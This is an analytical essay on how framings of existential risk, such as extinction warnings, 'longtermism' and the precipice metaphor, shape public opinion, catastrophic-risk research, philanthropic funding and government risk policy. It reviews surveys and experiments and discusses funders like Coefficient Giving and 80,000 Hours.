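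The researchers had a practical interest in the answer. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want a warning about extinction to fail, but they argue for a strategy based on everyday concerns. That strategy could also change what the campaign achieves, because people who join out of fear for their jobs may demand retraining schemes or limits on automation, neither of which would do much to stop a misaligned superintelligence.

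#### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found a more encouraging result for people who talk about extinction directly. The study surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

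The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% category to the 60–80% category, but this overstates the change, since 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

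People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Among 15 who said they had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. However, people described their previous knowledge only after the event, so someone who had just learned a great deal might have underestimated how much they knew before.

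Both researchers took part in the event they studied. Kestin was the moderator. Soares was the speaker, co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the book's message. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and almost everyone there agreed with the statement about global priority before Soares spoke. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with it in a 2023 national poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

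The larger problem is that the study had no control group. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely if answers tended to rise as if rises and falls were equally likely. That is strong evidence that answers changed on the night, but it doesn't show why. Some people may have raised their answers to please the speaker, and the 40 who completed only the first survey may have included people who disagreed and left. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, used a simple control. It randomly assigned each expert one of four readings, with an ordinary magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk as the baseline. Kestin and Soares could have randomly assigned half of those interested to a talk on another subject and surveyed everyone again a month later.

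### "Longtermism" or "existential risk"

People who work on these threats also disagree about what to call the work. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) preferred "existential risk" because listeners learn from it that they and everyone they know might die. With "longtermism", the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority, listeners must first care about people in the year 30,000. Alexander thought the two rarely lead to different actions. As an exception, he described a donor who can either save a billion people from poverty for certain or prevent a 1% chance of a war that kills all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the options are equal for someone who counts only the living, but a longtermist would choose to prevent the war.

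For *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked about 2,100 American adults to rate a set of terms. Participants were randomly assigned to see the name, a description or both. As a name, "longtermism" was less popular than "existential risk reduction", and it also did worst with a description. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did relatively well in every version. In a separate study of about 1,200 British adults, the researchers estimated that around 70% of people would choose "effective giving", the next least popular item, over "longtermism".

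These comparisons mix the effect of a label with the effect of its definition. The description of existential risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, while the one for longtermism mentioned a future "hundreds or thousands of years away". Showing one group only the names avoids this problem, but many people in that group gave neutral answers, probably because they didn't know what the names meant. Rethink Priorities calls the studies pilots and warns that they could detect only fairly large differences.

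Mentioning extinction doesn't always put people off. In another of the pilots, with about 1,400 Americans, some read about strengthening health systems against pandemics, and others read about preventing man-made diseases that "could threaten the destruction of humanity". The two descriptions were about equally popular. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply refuse to engage with extinction, though people may like a cause without acting on it.

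Popularity may not be the right test of a label. MacAskill replied to Alexander that a movement should promote its goals, because people recruited with a warning about imminent death might leave if the danger receded. They might also decide that AI's benefits to them were worth the risk, and try to speed up its development. Asking people how much they like a name doesn't test this. Researchers would need to recruit people under different labels and see what they worked on a few years later.

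### Metaphors and fatalism

The experiment closest to Ord's precipice metaphor is about climate change. *Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024) examines whether frightening metaphors encourage "doomism", the belief that catastrophic warming is now inevitable. The analysis covers 1,201 Americans who accepted that climate change exists. Each read a short article that called it a cliff edge, a minefield or, in the control version, an issue. The researchers expected the cliff to do more harm than the minefield, because a cliff suggests that people are either safe or falling, while a minefield becomes more dangerous the further they walk. They also varied whether the text described people as acting, as in "we are driving the earth towards it".

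The cliff metaphor did not make people more fatalistic. The estimated chance that a reader thought the United States was unlikely to avoid the worst was 66% in the control version, 59% with the cliff and 58% with the minefield. Only the minefield differed significantly from the control, although the abstract reports an improvement for both metaphors. The two metaphors did not differ significantly from each other, and neither helped unless the text also described people as acting. Whichever version they read, 96% of readers considered the problem urgent, so a metaphor could do little to increase that share.

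This is mildly reassuring for Ord, because his image of a path that humanity has to walk gives people something to do, which seems to matter more than the landscape in the image. But the experiment measured hope about climate change, a familiar problem. It didn't ask anyone to choose between problems, and it excluded people who didn't believe in climate change, who might have reacted differently.

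Other metaphors do seem to affect urgency. *Navigating the climate change minefield* describes an earlier experiment by Flusberg and colleagues (2017), who compared a "war" against climate change with a "race" against it. Readers of the war version felt more urgency and were more willing to change their own behaviour, for instance by using less heating. Critics point out that war metaphors also evoke enemies and violence, and may lose their force through repetition.

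The "tipping point" metaphor also implies a threshold, and evidence from economic games suggests that it matters whether people know where the threshold is. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg asked groups of players to contribute money to avoid a large shared loss. Groups usually contributed enough when they knew the exact threshold, but fell short when they knew only that it lay within a range. The game varied what players knew about the threshold, not the metaphor used to describe it, but it suggests that a known threshold could help people cooperate. The thresholds for existential risk tend to be uncertain.

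#### How strong metaphors are in general

Most of these studies follow a design by Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), who asked people to read about rising crime in an invented city. Readers were more likely to want police and prisons when the text called crime a beast, and more likely to want social reform when it called crime a virus. Changing about one word produced a gap of nearly 20 percentage points.

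Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments, adding a version without a metaphor and, in two of them, asking for people's views before they read the text. They found no effect of the metaphor; reading about crime made people favour enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) found the effect again in new experiments, and argued that public opinion about crime had shifted and that the answer options had to reflect this. Even if they are right, an effect that depends on the right answer options is a weak basis for claims about how a metaphor shapes national policy.

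Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, also suggest that metaphors usually have small effects. Sopory and Dillard (2002) found an average correlation of 0.07 between using metaphors rather than literal language and persuading people, which is equivalent to a shift of about a seventh of a standard deviation. Some metaphors do better, particularly new ones that are easy to understand. Reading the word "precipice" once is unlikely to change many people's priorities, but a small effect could matter if millions of people encountered the same metaphor for years.

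#### An experiment on the precipice and the bottleneck

No published experiment appears to compare the "precipice" and "bottleneck" framings, although a precipice makes preventing the fall the obvious priority, while a bottleneck also draws attention to what gets through.

A good test would randomly assign people to read one of four short articles. One would use the precipice metaphor, one the bottleneck metaphor and one no metaphor. The fourth would say in literal language that humanity may survive with heavy and lasting losses. If it had the same effect as the bottleneck article, the effect would come from what the metaphor implies rather than the metaphor itself. All four should give the same probabilities, list the same threats in random order and describe people as equally able to act. The researchers should write several versions of each article so that the result doesn't depend on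 the wording of one.

Each person would then divide a fixed budget among AI safety, pandemic prevention, nuclear diplomacy, food reserves, seed banks and the protection of wild species, which forces a choice that ratings of concern do not. Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their prediction that people who read the bottleneck metaphor will give more to the last three. They should also ask whether people expect the danger to end, since both metaphors imply that it will, and repeat the budget question a month later with a small real donation.

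To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Sopory and Dillard's average, the experiment would need about 800 people per article, or 3,200 in all, and more to allow for people who don't return after a month. With around 240 people for each version of its text, the climate study would detect an effect that small only about a third of the time.

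## Records of research, funding and policy

In 2020, researchers who study global catastrophes wrote more about pandemics and the same amount or less about everything else. Covid probably explains this better than any metaphor could. Most of what institutions are recorded as doing could also be explained by events rather than metaphors.

### What researchers publish

For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, in July 2024 for every document that used the terms "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped the documents by their references, treating two as similar if they cited the same works. Roughly half shared too few references with the rest to be grouped. After the researchers also removed clusters on unrelated subjects, such as the "existential risk"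 that an illness poses to one patient, 1,105 documents remained in ten clusters.

Four clusters each cover a source of danger: AI, climate change, pandemics and new biotechnologies. The others cover the field's founding texts, governance, transhumanism, reasoning about risk, risk management, and food supplies after a catastrophe. Annual output grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI usually accounts for around a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change for slightly less. Nuclear war has no cluster, and ecological collapse and asteroids are largely missing.

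The search measures how often researchers use two terms, which is only loosely related to how much they study each threat. A low count for nuclear war therefore doesn't mean that few people study it. Research on nuclear war began decades before Bostrom defined existential risk, and people who work on it have their own literature to cite. For example, the search missed a study Jehn worked on, about growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, because it uses neither term. The search probably also undercounts AI research, since researchers publish much of the technical work on online forums that OpenAlex doesn't cover.

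AI's large share may also reflect the interests of the field's early scholars more than any framing of existential risk. Many of them were particularly interested in AI and wrote about it in the texts that later researchers cite. They might have studied AI under any definition of existential risk.

The food cluster is better evidence that a framing affected research. It began around 2015, and its researchers drew directly on the founding texts. They group volcanic eruptions and nuclear wars together as events that could block sunlight, then study how people would eat afterwards, including protein from microbes and food made from leaves. Researchers probably wouldn't have combined these subjects without first thinking about global catastrophes. However, a small group wrote most of these papers. Jehn works at one of the group's main institutions, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters,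 and so has an interest in how important this research looks.

Jehn and colleagues also describe a move away from studying single hazards, the approach they associate most with Ord's *The Precipice*, towards studying vulnerability and interactions between threats. They support this with a historical account, not a count of the papers on each side. The dates don't fit that account neatly, since Liu and colleagues published their article on boring apocalypses two years before Ord's book. The relative sizes of the clusters have also stayed fairly similar since about 2010. Counting the papers published each year that examine two or more threats together would be a better test.

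### Where the money went

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest private funders of work on these risks. The figures below come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

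In August 2026, it committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. These commitments may cover several years of spending, so a few large grants can make one month's total unusually high.

Funding for both AI and biosecurity roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. AI received 5.6 times as much as biosecurity in the first year and 5.4 times as much in the second, so the ratio hardly changed. If a framing had raised the priority of AI at the expense of pandemics, that ratio should have risen.

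Part of the increase came from Coefficient Giving having more money to give. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, and that money from donors other than Good Ventures, its main backer, more than doubled to over $200 million. AI grants grew about twice as fast as the total, so AI also became a higher priority. But the figures can't show whether that was because of an argument about extinction, rapid progress in AI or a larger supply of good projects.

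The two rows of the table are also related. When Coefficient Giving asked for biosecurity proposals in 2026, it said that AI could make novel biological weapons easier to develop. Some of the growth in biosecurity may therefore be a response to AI.

Funding for global health has continued as AI grants have grown. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell announced new support involving Coefficient Giving. GiveWell, which directs donations to programmes that save lives cheaply, made $418 million in grants in 2025 and had committed over $400 million by the middle of 2026.

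Funding for work on nuclear risk shrank when the MacArthur Foundation left the field, even though Ord thought the danger had grown. A single funder's decision can therefore affect funding more than a change in how writers describe a threat.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, roughly estimates in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that climate work receives $6–10 billion a year from philanthropists and about $1.6 trillion from all sources. Preventing pandemics receives about $1 billion from philanthropists, and total spending on preventing the worst ones is probably under $10 billion. By these estimates, climate change gets six to ten times as much philanthropic money and at least 160 times as much overall. On its list of problems, 80,000 Hours says that work against engineered pandemics gets one five-hundredth of what climate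 change does. In all three comparisons, pandemics look neglected relative to climate change, but the size of the gap varies widely.

### How 80,000 Hours ranks problems

The people behind 80,000 Hours began with global poverty. In 2009, they learned that the best health programmes in poor countries could do over a hundred times as much good as typical social work in rich ones. They turned next to factory farming, which affects far more individuals and attracts far less money, and then to future generations. They wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014 and put AI at the top of their list in 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected.

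In April 2025, the organisation went further and decided to put most of its new effort into AI. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, laws and norms for it are not yet settled, and the organisation is well placed to help. The first is a forecast based on recent progress. The second combines a fact about regulation with the idea that a "window of opportunity" will close, which resembles the "hinge of history". The third concerns the organisation's own abilities and would be a reason to specialise even if other threats were equally serious.

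Two months later, 80,000 Hours reorganised its list. According to *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), it replaced an article on stable totalitarianism with a "differently framed" one on people using AI to seize power, and moved the threat up to near the top. The new article also covers small groups that gain dangerous control without creating a totalitarian state. The organisation says it chose this framing to focus on the scenarios it already thought most severe and urgent, so its priorities seem to have shaped the framing rather than the other way round.

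The same revision put nuclear weapons under great-power conflict, so the list doesn't include them as a separate problem. This change fits Ord's view that war between great powers contributes much more to existential risk than nuclear war does directly.

80,000 Hours has kept its top three problems in the same order while moving its AGI forecast later. When Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced the list in January 2026, the top three were AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics, and according to the introduction, AGI might arrive as soon as 2030. 80,000 Hours has since changed this to "within the next decade" and now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. Keeping the same order may be reasonable, since a delay of a few years wouldn't make AI safe, but it shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the exact date.

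The next table separates the main reasons for the ranking.

| Reason | Framing or evidence? | Effect on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Future generations matter, so killing everyone is far worse than killing 99% | Framing: what counts as a loss | Raises extinction and lock-in |
| Animals' suffering matters | Framing: whose losses count | Raises factory farming |
| The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, for the time until AGI fell from 50 years to five after 2020 | Evidence, though only about opinions | Raises AI |
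| Official climate scenarios don't show civilisation ending | Evidence, judged against a definition | Lowers climate change |
| Fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing risks from AI | Evidence, but it depends on who counts | Raises AI |

80,000 Hours also considers how its list would change without some of these reasons. If it gave no weight to future generations or animals, but still expected AI to transform the world as soon as 2030, AI and biological risks would plausibly stay at the top because they threaten people alive today. If it also rejected its views on AI and existential risk, and its willingness to back uncertain projects, global health might come first. By the organisation's own account, AI's place on the list depends more on what it expects AI to do than on Parfit's comparison. That expectation is a judgement, and people who share all of the organisation's values could rank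 AI lower if they think it will change the world less.

For climate change, the framing affects which evidence matters. 80,000 Hours says that even with 5°C of warming, wheat yields in temperate regions would probably rise by about 18%, while maize yields near the equator would fall by about 24%. It also considers a pessimistic estimate that warming could cut world output by 30%. If growth would otherwise make people six times richer in 75 years, they would still be 4.2 times richer after that loss. These are good reasons to doubt that warming alone would end civilisation, but someone who worries about accumulative risk could accept every figure and still want to give climate change higher priority.

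The ranking records the organisation's advice and doesn't show how many people followed it. The organisation says the order is almost certainly wrong in some ways, and that it doesn't want everyone to work on the top problem.

### What governments count

Official definitions determine whether officials have to assess threats such as rising seas that slowly make a low-lying island nation uninhabitable. Its people would lose their country for good, but the rest of humanity would survive.

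The American Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 reserves the term "existential risk" for human extinction. Jehn and colleagues report that the research organisation RAND's assessment under the Act covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, and "sudden and severe changes" to the climate. That wording excludes sea-level rise over a century, however likely, because it is not sudden. The assessment also has no separate entry for concentration of power, which is second on 80,000 Hours' list.

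Britain distinguishes between acute risks, which are events that need an emergency response, and chronic risks, which do their damage gradually. Its National Risk Register concentrates on acute risks, and the government analyses chronic ones separately. For example, a storm surge that floods a coast belongs in the register, while rising seas on the same coast count as a chronic risk. The separation makes sense for emergency planners, whose job is to respond to events. But with the two apart, people can more easily miss how a chronic risk makes an acute one worse, which is the main concern of those who study accumulative risk.

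Some climate researchers use a much broader definition. Huggel and colleagues, whose work the review discusses, count threats to the survival and basic needs of a person, a community or a country as existential. On that definition, the island nation faces an existential risk. People who agree on how fast the sea is rising can therefore disagree about whether the risk is existential.

In a study published in 2020, Boyd and Wilson searched the UN's digital library for threats to humanity's existence and found that 69% of the mentions concerned nuclear war. In the research literature, by contrast, nuclear war has no cluster. The UN has negotiated over nuclear weapons since the 1940s, so its library contains decades of documents about them, and the difference doesn't show that diplomats use a better or worse framing. The study is also too early to show how far the recent interest in AI has changed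 the balance.

It is also unclear how much any of these texts have changed what governments do. Congress passed the American Act during Covid, which could by itself explain why it wanted a report on catastrophes. In 2024, UN members adopted the Pact for the Future, which mentions existential risks, but Jehn and colleagues say that much of it is still at the planning stage. They add that many countries leave global catastrophes out of their risk assessments. Most agencies deal with only one kind of hazard, and the charts officials use can put very different disasters in the same category. If the highest category starts at a thousand deaths, for example, it includes both a flood that kills two thousand people and a war that kills a billion.

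### Whether extinction took attention from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi found little evidence that warnings about extinction distract individual readers from the harms AI is already causing. In 2023, critics also worried about where institutions were putting their attention and money.

Grants to organisations working on present harms did not fall immediately. This table covers the groups that received money from the same foundation in both 2021 and 2023, and shows each grant as an average per year.

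| Foundation and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.11 million | $0.44 million |
| Ford to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $0.33 million | $0.55 million |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.10 million | $0.18 million |

In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also promised over $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable. These grants are evidence against a sudden loss of funding. They don't rule out a slower loss, because foundations often take months to approve a grant, and the recipients might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

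Public interest in present harms mostly held up too. Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and copyright rose after the spring of 2023, though searches for autonomous weapons fell. Several well-known critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers faster than before. But interest in AI overall was growing rapidly, so searches about present harms could have risen even if discussion of extinction was drawing some attention away from them.

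In a simple statistical model meant to remove the effect of general interest in AI, when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which is unlikely. It also implies that interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, a researcher known for working on existential risk, so its small effects aren't very reliable.

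President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. At Britain's AI Safety Summit, also in 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects related to existential risk, and only one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That division of labour is sensible if those processes have enough time and money, but the summit's agenda doesn't show whether they do.

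The clearest case of crowding out is at 80,000 Hours, where the focus on AI displaces work on other causes more than work on AI's present harms. 80,000 Hours said in 2025 that it would do little or no research into careers outside AI, list fewer jobs in other areas on its job board and stop writing most articles on other subjects. It acknowledged that those areas would become more neglected. Its staff have limited hours, whereas Coefficient Giving had a growing budget and could increase its AI grants without cutting biosecurity. Whether one cause displaces another may depend more on whether resources are growing than on how people describe the threats.

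#### Two public warnings

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. This framing put a danger that many people considered science fiction beside two that governments already took seriously.

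Attention to extinction from AI rose that spring, but the statement can't have caused all of it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in training the most advanced systems, and in early May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, left Google to warn about AI. People who changed their minds in June could have been responding to any of these events or to their own experience with the new chatbots. The statement was also partly a response to the same progress in AI, so even if funding shifted soon after its publication, the timing would not show that its wording caused the shift.

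The problem is worse for the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, because by then AI was advancing faster and real incidents had given people new reasons to worry. A rise in funding or a new law afterwards could have happened without the letter. Dated notes from the meetings where funders and ministers made their decisions would be more useful than totals. If the notes show that they planned to act before the letter appeared, the letter can't have been the original cause. If they changed a plan soon afterwards and cited an argument found only in the letter, that would be much better evidence that it had an effect.
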